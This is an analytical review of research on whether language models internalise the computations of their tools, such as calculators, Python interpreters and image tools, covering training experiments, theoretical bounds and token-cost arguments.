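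The researchers also looked at why the tool gap hardly grew. They split the gap into four parts, gains and losses with a tool call and gains and losses without one. Each part is the product of three numbers. For gains with a call, these are the share of questions the model fails without the tool, the chance that it calls the tool on such a question, and the chance that it then answers correctly. If a model fails 40% of the questions without the tool, calls the tool on half of those, and then answers half of that group correctly, the calls add 10 points. If training cuts the failures to 30% and nothing else changes, the calls add only 7.5 points. A model's general improvement can therefore shrink the benefit of its tool even if it uses the tool as well as before.

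During tool training, the gains from tool calls rose early and then levelled off in Qwen2.5-VL, but fell throughout in Qwen3-VL. The losses shrank in both models. Bad calls spoiled fewer answers in Qwen3-VL, and the tool description in the prompt, by itself, spoiled fewer answers in Qwen2.5-VL.

That distraction can be large. When the researchers showed the models the description but blocked the calls, accuracy was 5.8 points lower than with no description for Qwen2.5-VL and 13.0 points lower for Qwen3-VL. The description had very little effect on Qwen3-VL when calls worked, so most of its drop probably came from relying on blocked calls.

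Training did little for the hardest questions. Ma and colleagues examined 370 questions that Qwen2.5-VL failed both before and after training, and still failed when the tool was available. The model did not call the tool on 271 of them. The researchers sampled 100 of those 271 and judged that it should have called the tool on 82. So a model can train with a tool for a long time without learning to do the tool's work itself or to use the tool very well.

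### A search for absorption where it could occur

In *Tool-to-Self*, Cui, Dong and colleagues (2026) did find some absorption during ordinary tool training. They trained Qwen2.5-VL from the same starting point four times with tools and four times without. The tools read text, extracted data from charts and located objects. They then looked only at repairable questions, which the original model failed by itself but answered correctly when given the tool's result.

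absorption rate = repairable questions that only the tool-trained model solves without tools ÷ all repairable questions

Here "only" means that the control fails the question. Cui and colleagues call this quantity the internalization rate.

The researchers also separated two reasons a tool might help. Software usually shrinks a large photograph before a vision model receives it, so a price tag that is legible in the original may become a smudge. They therefore ran each tool on the shrunken image. If the result still corrected the answer, the evidence was already in the model's input, and the tool only supplied the computation needed to extract it. If the result no longer helped, the tool had been supplying information that the model never received.

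For questions whose evidence was in the input, the absorption rate peaked at about 0.19 after 163 training steps and then fell to 0.14. The rate stayed at about 0.02 for questions whose evidence was missing. When the researchers raised the image resolution enough to preserve that evidence, the model absorbed those questions almost as readily as the others, so the low rate was due to the input rather than something else about the questions.

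The later fall from 0.19 to 0.14 makes sense, because the model was rewarded for right answers and not for keeping a skill it could replace with a tool call. The tool-trained model's overall score peaked at 0.76, above the control's 0.72, but then declined while the control's kept improving.

The two studies can be reconciled because Ma and colleagues compared net accuracy on all questions, while Cui and colleagues counted changes in one direction on a selected group. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 questions are repairable and the absorption rate is 0.14. Absorption then accounts for 14 questions, or 1.4 percentage points of overall accuracy. If the control solves 10 questions that the tool-trained model fails, the net difference is only 0.4 points. Differences as small as those between Ma and colleagues' models and their controls are therefore compatible with this much absorption.

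Some of the 0.14 may also be due to chance, because two training runs never fail exactly the same questions. Cui and colleagues treat 0.02 as the noise level, but that figure comes from questions the model could hardly answer without the tool, so chance differences should be rare there. They are probably more common on questions whose evidence the model can see. Comparing two of the control runs would give a fairer estimate of the noise.

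### Making a model absorb its tools

Stronger evidence that weights can take over a tool's work comes from the rest of Cui and colleagues' study, where they tried to cause absorption deliberately. Their method works like this:

1. They fine-tune the model on trajectories in which a tool's result repaired a wrong answer. The loss also covers the tool's results, at a low weight, so the model learns to predict them. Ordinary tool training masks these tokens.
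2. During reinforcement learning, some calls go unanswered. The model then has to write the result it expects and continue from that. The chance of this rises steadily until, after 500 of the 600 steps, the model never sees a real result.
3. The real tool still runs out of the model's sight, and the reward includes a bonus for predictions that resemble its output.
4. The same model, given the real results, also acts as its own teacher. Training moves the model's next-token probabilities toward the ones it would have if it could see those results.

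The table compares the full method with versions that lack some part of it. Fidelity is how closely the model's predicted tool results match the real ones late in training, with 1 being a perfect match.

| Training | Average score | Absorption rate | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control without tools | 70.8 | – | – |
| Full method | 74.3 | 0.42 | 0.783 |
| No prediction of results in fine-tuning | 71.5 | 0.18 | 0.486 |
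| No resemblance bonus and no self-teaching | 72.1 | 0.16 | 0.552 |
| All tools removed at once at step 250 | 72.5 | 0.27 | 0.665 |
| A cost for each call instead of withdrawal | 71.9 | 0.13 | – |

The absorption rate was three times as high as under ordinary tool training, and removing almost any part of the method lowered it considerably. Without the tools, the model still led the original model when both had 256 attempts per question, which suggests it learned something new rather than just succeeding more often on questions the original could sometimes answer. But it absorbed fewer than half of the questions that should have been within reach. On a test of reading text in images, it scored 81.2, compared with 88.2 for the best model with working tools.

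The model kept writing tool requests after the researchers switched off tool execution. The requests apparently helped it set a subgoal, such as reading a particular label. With execution off and the tool instructions removed from the prompt, average accuracy fell by less than 1.6%. The number of tool requests is therefore a poor measure of how much a model needs its tools.

*SpatialCLI* (2026) reports a similar result for tools that analyse space and position. It measures absorption directly, with an index of how closely the model reproduces the tools' outputs when it cannot call them. After deliberate absorption, the model scored 72.7 when answering without tools, compared with 52.7 after reinforcement learning without tools. The tools still improved the results somewhat, but the model no longer needed them to do the tasks.

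### How much carries over to calculators and interpreters

A calculator adds no information to the question, since 127 × 82 already determines the answer. The same is true of an interpreter running a self-contained program, or a proof checker examining a complete proof. In Cui and colleagues' terms, these tools only supply computation, so the barrier that held absorption at 0.02 for some image questions doesn't apply to them. That barrier remains for a search engine, or for an interpreter that opens a file the model has never seen, because practice at predicting the tool's output can't supply a fact that is in neither the weights nor the context.

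In other ways, exact checkers are harder to absorb. A rough prediction of a tool's output may be good enough to answer a question about a picture, but one wrong digit makes the answer to a multiplication wrong. Image tools also do things that vision models already do fairly well in a single pass, such as reading and locating, whereas long arithmetic and program execution need many dependent steps, and an early error makes the later steps wrong. The image studies show that absorption can happen and that ordinary tool training produces little of it, but we can't predict from them how much would happen with arithmetic.

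### What a mathematics model keeps without its interpreter

Cheng and colleagues tested mathematical reasoning with and without a Python interpreter, starting from two Qwen3 reasoning models with 4 billion and 30 billion weights. Before further training, the models hardly ever called the interpreter, but having access to it lowered their scores on BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition-style problems. The smaller model fell from 54.3% to 50.3% and the larger one from 66.0% to 58.0%. This resembles the distraction that Ma and colleagues saw in vision models.

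Fine-tuning the 4-billion-parameter model only on trajectories with tool calls made it better with the interpreter, but its accuracy on BeyondAIME without the interpreter fell from 54.3% to 34.1%. In the tool-free setting, the model still wrote programs, invented their outputs and continued from them, often until it ran out of tokens. It ran out in 44% of its attempts, compared with none before the fine-tuning.

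If every attempt that hit the token limit failed, the model got about 61% of the other attempts right, which made up 56% of the total. That is no worse than the original 54.3%, although the finished attempts probably include more of the easy problems. This is consistent with the model having kept most of its mathematical ability but getting stuck in a routine that needed an interpreter. Adding text-only solutions to the fine-tuning data brought tool-free accuracy back up to 49.0% and reduced the share of attempts that ran out of tokens to 19%.

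The full recipe also limits the length of the example solutions and adds reinforcement learning on very hard problems. The resulting models, called TRICE, had higher average tool-free scores across five competition tests than the models they started from (see table).

| Model | Before training, no tool | After training, no tool | After training, with tool | Part of the gain left without the tool |
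|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights | 58.2% | 61.7% | 72.2% | 3.5 of 14.0 points (25%) |
| 30 billion weights | 67.1% | 72.8% | 81.9% | 5.7 of 14.8 points (39%) |

Most of the gain disappears without the interpreter, and the share that remains depends on how the scores are averaged. The published averages are not plain means of the five scores. With plain means, only 2.0 of the 14.4 points gained remain for the smaller model (14%) and 3.6 of 15.0 for the larger one (24%). The smaller model's tool-free score on the 2025 AIME fell from 82.5% to 79.2%.

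The points that remain may not come from training with the interpreter. Cheng and colleagues didn't train a control on the same hard problems without tools, and such practice usually improves mathematical reasoning by itself. In Ma and colleagues' study, general practice explained nearly all of the tool-free gain. The TRICE results are therefore good evidence that a model can learn to use an interpreter without getting worse at working alone, but weak evidence that it learned to do any of the interpreter's work itself.

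### A lost habit or a lost ability

A model that fails without its tool may have lost the ability to do the work, or it may have only stopped attempting the work itself. In the second case, a little retraining might bring the skill back, so a collapse in scores after the tool is removed is not enough for an overseer to conclude that the model is now harmless in that area.

A student project at Stanford University produced an extreme case with Countdown, a puzzle in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. The students first fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion weights on solutions in which a much larger model often called a calculator. They then gave it 100 steps of reinforcement learning in one of three ways: with no calculator, with a calculator always available, or with the calculator's availability falling steadily to zero over the first two-thirds of the training.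 The table shows how often a single attempt succeeded.

| Calculator during reinforcement learning | Test without calculator | Test with calculator |
|---|---|---|
| Never available | 36.8% | 48.4% |
| Always available | 3.6% | 54.3% |
| Gradually withdrawn | 36.8% | 48.8% |

The test had only 50 puzzles, with 16 attempts at each, and the students trained each version once. Most of these scores have a margin of error of 9 to 12 points, which is far too small to explain the difference between 3.6% and 36.8%.

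The model that had always had a calculator still wrote calls to it in about two-thirds of its attempts after the calculator was removed. In one attempt, where it had to make 17 from 49, 41 and 73, it wrote a call to compute 73 − 49 − 41, received no result, and then repeatedly sent the number 17 to the missing calculator until it ran out of room. That expression equals −17, and the solution is 49 + 41 − 73, though the students describe the attempt as finding the right value and failing to submit it. A working calculator would have exposed the mistake, but without one the model filled in the target number.

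The students think the model lost a behaviour and not a capability. The endless calls certainly point to a broken habit, but the model's 54.3% with the calculator doesn't show that it could still do the arithmetic alone. Without the calculator, it solved only 21.2% of the puzzles even with eight attempts at each, compared with 60.2% for the version that never had a calculator.

Researchers could better tell the two apart by blocking the marker that opens a call, so that the model has to write something else, or by fine-tuning it briefly on a few tool-free solutions. If its score recovered almost at once, the ability had been there all along. Hao and colleagues' collapsed models are an example of a skill surviving in this way, since they still did relatively well in a different call format.

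The collapse also depended on how strong the habit was at the start. The students fine-tuned another version on a small set of examples that left it making very few calls. After reinforcement learning with the calculator always available, this version solved 57.9% of puzzles without it, slightly more than the 55.1% it reached when trained without a calculator. The fine-tuning that produced the strong habit may also have destroyed some real ability. Even when the strong-habit version never had a calculator during reinforcement learning, it scored about 18 points lower than a model that had skipped the extra fine-tuning.

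Gradually withdrawing the calculator prevented the collapse. The students think the model also learned to do the calculator's arithmetic itself, because its average reward kept rising, from 0.420 to 0.485, after the calculator was gone. But practice alone can also improve a model, and the control that never had a calculator reached exactly the same 36.8%. With eight attempts, the gradual-withdrawal model scored 65.0% and the control 60.2%, a difference well within the margin of error. One of the successful solutions that the students print as examples of learned arithmetic also gives 44 × 19 as 876, when it is 836. The experiment shows that gradual withdrawal can protect a model's own arithmetic, but gives little reason to think that it improves that arithmetic more than practice without a calculator does.

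### Training a network to imitate an interpreter

The clearest cases of a network absorbing an interpreter come from training it to predict what a program will do. According to *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026), researchers in 2021 were already training networks to predict the intermediate values of Python programs. The first openly available large language model to do this at scale was the Code World Model, which Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team released with the report *CWM* (2025).

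The team ran more than 120 million Python functions and recorded the values of the local variables before each line. This record is called an execution trace. For a function that adds 1 to its input, the trace might list x as 3, then the line that computes v = x + 1, then v as 4. The model receives the source code and learns to write the trace, so the interpreter's results are training targets instead of being masked.

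To see what the traces contributed, the team trained smaller versions of the model, with 8 billion weights, with and without traces on the same amount of text. In a test called CruxEval, the model predicted the output of 44.6% of short Python functions without traces and 73.9% with them. This comparison has the control that the TRICE study lacked, and it measures agreement with the interpreter directly, so the 29-point difference is strong evidence of absorption. But the model repaired bugs in real software about equally often without traces (18.6%) and with them (18.4%), so learning to imitate an interpreter evidently did not make it better at a task for which programmers use one.

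The released model has 32 billion weights. When it wrote out full traces on CruxEval, it got 88.0% of the final outputs right and predicted 96.9% of the intermediate states exactly. When it reasoned in ordinary language, it got 94.3% of the outputs right but used more than twice as many tokens. Although the model learned to do much of an interpreter's work itself, it also learned to use real tools. In part of its mathematics training it could call a Python interpreter up to four times per problem, and in its software training it ran commands and tests.

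The imitation has weaknesses that a real interpreter does not. Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging code world models*, tested the same model on programs that apply several functions in a row. With five nested functions on numbers, lists and other simple data, it made no mistakes in 70 cases. With functions on strings, it was right 95.3% of the time for one function, 75% for two and 25% for five. If each function had an independent 95.3% chance of success, five in a row would succeed about 79% of the time, so nesting must make the individual steps harder.

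Rahmani attributes this to tokenization, because the same characters can form different tokens depending on what surrounds them. For example, a hyphen followed by a full stop is one token when it stands alone, but not inside a certain longer string. A model that has to split that string at the pair may then fail to find the pair. An interpreter works on the characters, so it never has this problem.

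Long programs cause a different kind of error. In another test, each line shuffled the values of five variables, and the model had to track them through up to 128 lines. Its accuracy fell sharply beyond 64 lines, mostly because it miscopied the next line of the program and then correctly executed the miscopied line. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at every step, the model still had the right values 90% of the time after 128 lines. If errors are independent, that is about one error in 1,200 steps, which is low for a neural network but far too high for an interpreter. Some programs also need traces that exceed the model's output limit.

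High scores on familiar programs may also overstate what the network has learned. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) keeps the programs the same but gives the model altered formal rules for what their symbols mean. A model that works from the rules should change its answers to match, but the models tended to rely on the meanings they already associated with the symbols. A network can imitate ordinary Python without being able to handle altered rules, but if it relies on familiar patterns, it is more likely to make mistakes on an unusual program.

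### Rewriting tool calls as ordinary working

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Tool Knowledge into Language Models via Back-Translated Traces*, tried to teach a model the steps behind a tool's results. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini attempted about 25,000 competition problems using SymPy, a program that does exact algebra and calculus, and the researchers kept the 11,600 solutions with correct answers. A language model then rewrote each SymPy call as worked steps in plain text. If SymPy had solved a pair of equations, for example, the text might subtract one from the other and solve for x. Another language model checked that the text reached SymPy's result, and a last stage merged it with the rest of the solution so that no tool is mentioned.

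They fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 mathematics model with 7 billion weights on these solutions and tested it without tools.

| Test | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 7.8% | 10.0% | +2.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 41.2% | 43.1% | +1.9 |
| AMC | 51.2% | 52.4% | +1.2 |
| MATH500 | 82.4% | 78.2% | −4.2 |
| GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.1% | −4.4 |

The gains on the three harder tests are small, and the losses on the two easier ones are larger. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model learned to overcomplicate simple problems. They did not train a control model on equally detailed solutions written without SymPy, so even the small gains may come from the style of the solutions rather than from anything SymPy computed.

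The method is also limited because the model that writes the working can't use SymPy, so it can only produce steps that a language model could already carry out. It failed most often on tasks such as solving inequalities and systems of equations, and did best on simpler ones such as finding the degree of a polynomial. When it failed repeatedly, the researchers kept the original call and its result, and relied on the final rewriting step to fit them into the solution. The student model was therefore least likely to see working it could learn from for the calculations where an exact checker was most useful.

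## Whether a network could do the checker's work itself

Experiments on absorption measure what particular training runs put into the weights. They can't settle what a network could do with better training or more room to write. When people say that a language model needs an outside checker, they may mean any of these:

- The weights cannot do the checker's work at all.
- The weights could do it, but the model would have to write more tokens than anyone can afford.
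- The model could do it at a reasonable length, but would make mistakes.

If it is impossible for a network to do the checker's work itself, removing the checker permanently removes the ability. If the work is only expensive or error-prone for the network, cheaper tokens or better training could restore the ability.

### A proof built on an unguessable number

In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Heng Lin and Zhongwen Xu set out to prove that a tool extends what a model can do at all. Their proof concerns a model's support, which is the set of trajectories y that the model writes with a probability above zero when it is given a problem x:

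support = { y : p(y | x) > 0 }

*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) includes a theorem that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards cannot enlarge a model's support, the set of trajectories with nonzero probability, because a trajectory that never occurs never earns a reward. But a language model normally gives every token at least a tiny probability, so almost any text is already in its support. Empirical support is more useful here because it includes only trajectories whose probability is at least some threshold ε.

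According to Lin and Xu's first theorem, there is a threshold and a family of problems for which the tool-using model's empirical support contains all of the text-only model's and something more. The proof has two halves:

1. The tool-using model can write anything the text-only model can, simply by never calling its tool.
2. Suppose the solution needs a value from a random oracle, an imaginary black box that answers each new query with m random bits and gives the same bits if the query comes again. The tool-using model can ask the box. The text-only model has to guess, and it gets all m bits right with probability 2⁻ᵐ. Its chance of writing the solution is therefore the tool-using model's chance multiplied by 2⁻ᵐ.

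With m = 20, if the tool-using model writes a solution half the time, the model without the tool has about a one in two million chance of writing it. A threshold of 1% then separates the two models.

A Python interpreter differs from a random oracle because it runs programs, in which each step follows from earlier ones. Lin and Xu offer the oracle as an idealisation of hash functions such as SHA-256, which turn any input into a number that looks random. But SHA-256 is a published algorithm made up of 64 rounds of simple operations on bits, and a model that carried out every round correctly would get the right value without guessing. The proof rules out only guessing, so it leaves open whether a network could calculate the value itself.

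The argument fits a search engine much better, because a search result can contain facts that no calculation would produce. Lin and Xu extend it to search in an appendix. For the same reason, absorption stayed near zero for image questions whose evidence the model never received.

The first half of the proof also has a gap. It holds for ordinary support, but the theorem is about empirical support. Suppose the text-only model writes a certain solution in 2% of its attempts. The tool-using model starts with a call in 90% of its attempts, so it writes that solution in only 0.2%. With a threshold of 1%, the tool-using model's empirical support excludes this solution, so it doesn't contain all of the text-only model's empirical support.

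One can repair this by counting only correct solutions and choosing a model that calls its tool only on problems where it has no likely solution in text. The theorem then holds, but it proves only that such a model could exist, not that training produces one.

### Stored facts and rules

A network could also have a tool's answers ready because it has memorised them. Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, proved a limit on this by counting. If a network has P weights and each takes b bits, there are at most 2^(bP) different networks. To be able to memorise any possible database, there must be at least as many networks as databases. For a database that lists several attributes for each of N people, this gives

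P ≥ (N ÷ b) × sum over attributes of log₂(number of possible values)

Their experiments used made-up biographies with 7 possible birthplaces, 16,800 birth dates, 213 addresses and 100 occupations, so each biography holds about 31 bits. Earlier experiments suggest that real networks store about 2 bits per weight, so storing a million biographies would take nearly 16 million weights.

A single transformer (the kind of network behind today's language models) with at most eight blocks of layers can answer questions about any number of people if it can query an outside database. It only has to recognise which attribute the user wants, copy the person's name into a query, and copy the returned value into the answer. Its size depends on the number of attributes but not on the number of people.

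Houliston and colleagues then trained small transformers from scratch. To recall 95% of the facts, the memorising models needed about eight more weights for each extra fact. Models trained to query a database stopped needing more weights at around 1,000 facts. With fewer facts than that, these models memorised too, and did badly when given a database they had never seen.

The researchers also taught up to 50,000 facts to existing models with 135 million to 8 billion weights. Memorising the facts made the models, especially the small ones, worse at a general language test. Learning to query for them instead took fewer than 20 training steps and left the scores almost unchanged.

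This theorem has little bearing on calculators. Its bound depends on the logarithm of the number of possible databases. There are enormously many possible sets of biographies but only one multiplication table, and the logarithm of one is zero, so the bound requires no weights for the table. Houliston and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they made members of the same family share birthplaces, addresses and occupations. The models needed fewer weights when the facts followed a pattern more closely.

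A network can add without storing a table of sums, though *T1* (2025) applies a memorisation bound to arithmetic. *T1* argues that, when the task is to judge whether a + b = c, a tool saves the model from memorising the full table. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a transformer with five parameters that adds 10-digit numbers and got all 10,010 test sums right. A table of all sums of two 10-digit numbers would have about 10²⁰ entries. An AI agent designed the network from the rules of addition in eight minutes, for $1.05. The network produces the sum one digit at a time and passes each carry along through the digits it has already written.

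### What a single pass can compute

A language model produces each token by passing its input through a fixed number of layers, so one pass can do a lot of work in parallel but only a limited number of steps that depend on one another. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) treats a pass as a circuit whose depth does not grow with the input, and defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy any such circuit can reach. If a model's written working is erased and it must answer at once, its accuracy cannot exceed this ceiling, however it was trained. The result makes precise an older argument by Kambhampati and colleagues that a model which replies immediately cannot be working out a long problem.

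In the main test case, the model gets a list of shuffles of five objects and must give their combined effect. There are 60 possible answers, and He and colleagues cite an earlier result that the ceiling for long lists is no better than guessing. They trained small four-layer transformers on lists of 8 to 128 shuffles. Models that wrote down the running result after every shuffle solved lists of every length, but fell to chance when the researchers erased this working. Those trained to answer directly managed short lists, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. With more layers, they could handle longer lists before failing.

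Language models also rely heavily on written working to solve ordinary mathematics problems. He and colleagues found that open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights scored 52 to 82 percentage points lower on MATH-500 and AIME without their working. These figures apply only to the models tested, since the best score a network could reach on these tests without working is unknown.

The bound applies to tasks whose chain of dependent steps keeps getting longer, such as running an arbitrary program, but not to every calculation. Circuits of constant depth can multiply numbers of any length if they are wide enough and contain gates that output the majority value of their inputs, which He and colleagues allow. A deeper network may also be enough for problems of a fixed size.

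### Putting an interpreter in the weights

When a model writes out its working, each token starts a new pass through the network that can build on the previous ones. Theorists have known for years that a transformer with unlimited room to write can carry out any computation, and engineers have now built working examples. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes a transformer that executes C programs for millions of steps in seconds. According to *Loom* (2026), this transformer has only seven layers and works as an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level language that C compiles to. It takes in the program as tokens and writes out a record of the execution as it runs.

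Other engineers have built processors into existing language models. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) lists several such projects, including QwenPU and Qwenputer, which both put a processor into the weights of the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B.

So a network can do an interpreter's work, at least in some cases. The same goes for the work of a calculator or a proof checker, since these are also programs. But people designed these interpreters and placed them in the weights, whereas the models in the absorption experiments had to learn from examples. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the theory, describes relating such formal results to real trained models as a central challenge for the field.

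For another kind of network, theorists can say exactly what taking in a tool costs. Zubić, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?*, studied networks that read one token at a time and carry a fixed amount of memory forward. If a tool can be in only a limited number of states, and its commands and replies come from fixed lists, the network can do without it by keeping track of the tool's state along with its own:

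extra memory = log₂(number of tool states), rounded up, plus a small constant

A tool that remembers whether it has seen an odd or an even number of ones has two states, so a network needs about one bit of internal memory to replace it. Replacing a computer with a gigabyte of memory would take about 8 billion bits. No fixed amount of internal memory can replace a tool with unlimited memory. Even a very simple tool of this kind, a tape on which the network can read, write and move one cell at a time, gives the network the power of a general-purpose computer. Zubić and colleagues stress that these results concern what a network could represent, not what it would learn.

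### The cost in tokens

Lin and Xu's second argument does not need an oracle. Suppose a solution requires a check on every number from 1 to 10 million. A model can write this as a short loop in code, which takes a few dozen tokens, but going through the checks one by one in prose takes many millions.

The paper defines a strategy as a group of trajectories that use the same algorithm. A strategy is feasible under a budget of B tokens if the model can write at least one version of it in at most B tokens, counting the problem, the model's text, and everything sent to or returned by the tool. The second theorem states that for any non-trivial class of problems there is a problem size at which, for any budget, the tool-using model has more feasible strategies.

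In that order, the statement means that a single problem size exceeds every budget, which is false. At ten tokens per check, a budget of 100 million tokens covers all 10 million checks. In their proof, Lin and Xu fix the budget first and then choose a problem large enough to exceed it. The correct statement is that for every budget, some problem size makes the written-out strategy too long to fit.

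Even the corrected theorem is about which strategies a model can carry out, not which answers it can reach. For example, a text-only model can add up the numbers from 1 to 10 million without imitating the loop a program would run, because a school formula gives the total in one line.

The model can also spend more compute on a program's input than on the program itself. One of Lin and Xu's examples is a system of 1,000 equations with 1,000 unknowns, which a single library call solves. If the system's million coefficients are in the prompt, both models have to process them, and the tool's advantage is much smaller than a comparison of a few tokens with a billion operations suggests. The advantage is largest when a short query starts a long computation, or when the data is in a file that only the interpreter has to read.

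The main point still holds, and newer theory gives a better idea of how much computation this would take. Li, Svete and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* that a transformer can execute ordinary textbook algorithms in its written working at close to their usual speed. Each time the algorithm changes a memory cell, the transformer writes the cell's address and new value. To read a cell, it searches its own text for the latest entry with that address.

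If the algorithm takes t steps on numbers of w bits, this simulation needs about t × w² tokens, or t × w if the algorithm never multiplies or divides. Earlier constructions needed about t² tokens, which is far more for long computations. Just writing down t numbers of w bits takes tokens in proportion to t × w, so this method can't be shortened much further.

Sorting a million items takes roughly 20 million steps. Even at one token per step, the model would write 20 million tokens, while a Python program can sort a file with one command. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof that for multiplication, finding a median, and deciding whether a count is odd or even, the length of the written working must grow at least in proportion to the length of the input. That proof covers simplified transformers in which each part of the attention mechanism looks at only one position. The circuits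 in He and colleagues' bound can multiply in a single pass because they are more powerful than these transformers.

The budget argument is therefore sound for long computations, but the length at which it starts to apply increases as tokens get cheaper. GPT-5 uses 8,700 tokens per multiplication, which is wasteful compared with one line of Python but easily affordable.

### What the experiment on Qwen3-8B adds

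Lin and Xu also tested their claim on hard mathematics problems. They trained Qwen3-8B with a Python interpreter on 10,000 problems, using the reinforcement learning method DAPO with groups of eight attempts. They then compared it with a text-only model on two years of the AIME and on the 512 hardest olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH whose answers a program could mark reliably. The table shows pass@1 and pass@256.

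| Test | Text only, 1 attempt | With interpreter, 1 attempt | Text only, 256 attempts | With interpreter, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3% | 78.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.8% | 68.4% | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| Omni-MATH, 512 problems | 35.9% | 51.3% | 68.4% | 82.0% |

On the AIME, the differences at 256 attempts are two and three problems. The Omni-MATH result is much stronger. Of the 512 problems, the tool-using model solved about 79 (15.4%) that the text-only model never solved, and failed about nine (1.8%) that the text-only model did solve. With eight attempts, the tool-using model solved as many problems as the text-only model did with 256.

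The conference abstract for *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* describes such problems as "fundamentally out of reach" for text-only models. The experiment can't show that, because a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average still has a 60% chance of failing all 256. The text-only model's score was also still rising, from 65.8% at 128 attempts to 68.4% at 256. Every attempt had to end within 16,384 tokens, so a correct text-only solution that needed 20,000 would count as a failure. The result supports the claim about budgets, but not the claim that text-only models can't solve these problems at all.

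The two models also probably didn't have equal training. Lin and Xu say they trained a text-only model with reinforcement learning as a baseline, and they show its progress during training. But in the comparison behind the table, they label the tool-using model as trained by reinforcement learning and the other only as Qwen3 8B. The text-only scores therefore seem to come from the original model. If so, the differences in scores reflect both the interpreter and the extra training.

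This probably matters more for single attempts than for 256. In Xu and Wang's Countdown experiment, reinforcement learning greatly improved the model's first attempt but hardly changed how many puzzles it could solve within 16 attempts. Wu and colleagues compared models before and after such training, with the same number of attempts, and found that more questions went from solved to unsolved than from unsolved to solved. Extra training without a tool would therefore be unlikely to produce a gain of 14 points at 256 attempts.

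The interpreter also helped on abstract problems. Lin and Xu had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how suited each Omni-MATH problem was to a standard algorithm, given the problem and the idea of its solution. The tool-using model's lead was largest on the most algorithmic problems but still about 9 points on the least algorithmic ones.

Their examples suggest why. In one problem, the model had to find the largest number λ with a certain property. It got √3 from a simple case, had Python compute the roots of a few other equations, found nothing that contradicted √3, and then looked for an algebraic argument. A mathematician would call this problem abstract, but the model only needed a number as its final answer, and numerical experiments are a good way to find one.

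Lin and Xu noticed that their model usually reasoned in text first and called the interpreter near the end. They suspected that earlier calls would encourage more exploration, but adding a bonus for them to the reward made training collapse. When all eight attempts at a problem are right, their rewards differ only by the bonus, so about half of these correct attempts get a negative advantage for making their first call later than average.

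Their solution, called ASPO, adjusts the advantage after it has been calculated from right and wrong answers. For correct attempts that contain code,

new advantage = advantage + δ × (position of first call − group mean) ÷ mean response length

where δ is a negative number, so early calls raise the advantage. A cap keeps the adjustment below a fixed fraction of the original advantage (70% or 90%). Suppose a correct attempt has an advantage of 1, the group's first calls come at token 4,000 on average, responses average 10,000 tokens and δ is −2. An attempt that first calls at token 2,000 gets 1.4, and one that waits until token 6,000 gets 0.6. Both are still positive, so training never punishes a correct attempt for a late call. If all eight attempts are right, the advantage is zero and so is the adjustment.

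ASPO moved the average first call from about token 4,000 to token 1,000 and raised the number of calls per problem from 1.3 to 3.3. Accuracy on the 2025 AIME stayed about the same. Developers can thus greatly change when and how often a model makes calls without changing what it can solve, at least on this test. The accuracy is no longer impressive, since *ASTER* (2026) reports 90.0% on the 2025 AIME for a tool-trained model half the size.

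### Errors that grow with length

Even when a model has enough tokens, it may make a mistake in a long calculation. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, measured this by giving Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 about 200,000 prompts. The prompts covered eight kinds of repetitive task, such as arithmetic and reversing a list, at varying lengths.

Their explanation is that the attention mechanism, which picks out the relevant earlier tokens, is always slightly off. These small errors add up over the context, and the model writes a wrong token once their total crosses a threshold. The resulting formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number q of ways in which the output can plausibly go wrong. For q = 2 and a task of length c, it reduces to

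accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 ÷ (r × c²))

With an illustrative noise rate of 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. If every step had a small, independent chance of failure, a model with 98% accuracy at length 50 would still have about 93% at length 200. Raju and Netrapalli found that assuming independent errors fits the data badly. Their formula fits most of the tasks well but fails completely in one case, which they attribute to additional effects.

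On this account, a model that fails at length 200 still has the algorithm. Other researchers had taken similar failures as a sign that reasoning collapses beyond a certain difficulty, or that transformers cannot combine simple functions into complex ones. If noise is the cause, accuracy should drop at greater lengths in better models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did stay accurate to greater lengths than the other two models on every task. The formula still predicts a drop at some length for any noise rate above zero, while a calculator stays accurate until it runs out of memory.

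A network can avoid this noise if engineers set its weights directly. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* sets the width of each added layer, and the number of inputs to each artificial neuron, so that rounding never changes a result. The compiled calculations are therefore exact, as they would be in an outside program.

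## What keeps tool calls in use and what removes them

A model that could do a calculator's work itself may still go on calling the calculator. Whether the checker is a permanent part of the system depends on why the calls continue, and there are three possible reasons:

- The model needs the checker. Without it, the answer is wrong however long the model works.
- The checker is cheaper. The model could reach the same answer in text, but would spend more tokens and time.
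- Someone wants an independent check. The answer may be just as good without the checker, but a person wants confirmation from a program that doesn't share the model's errors.

If a tool is necessary, scores are lower without it even when there is no limit on how much the model can write. If a tool saves resources, the saving can be measured in the resources used, but the score doesn't necessarily rise. An independent check may be valuable even if it neither raises the score nor saves resources.

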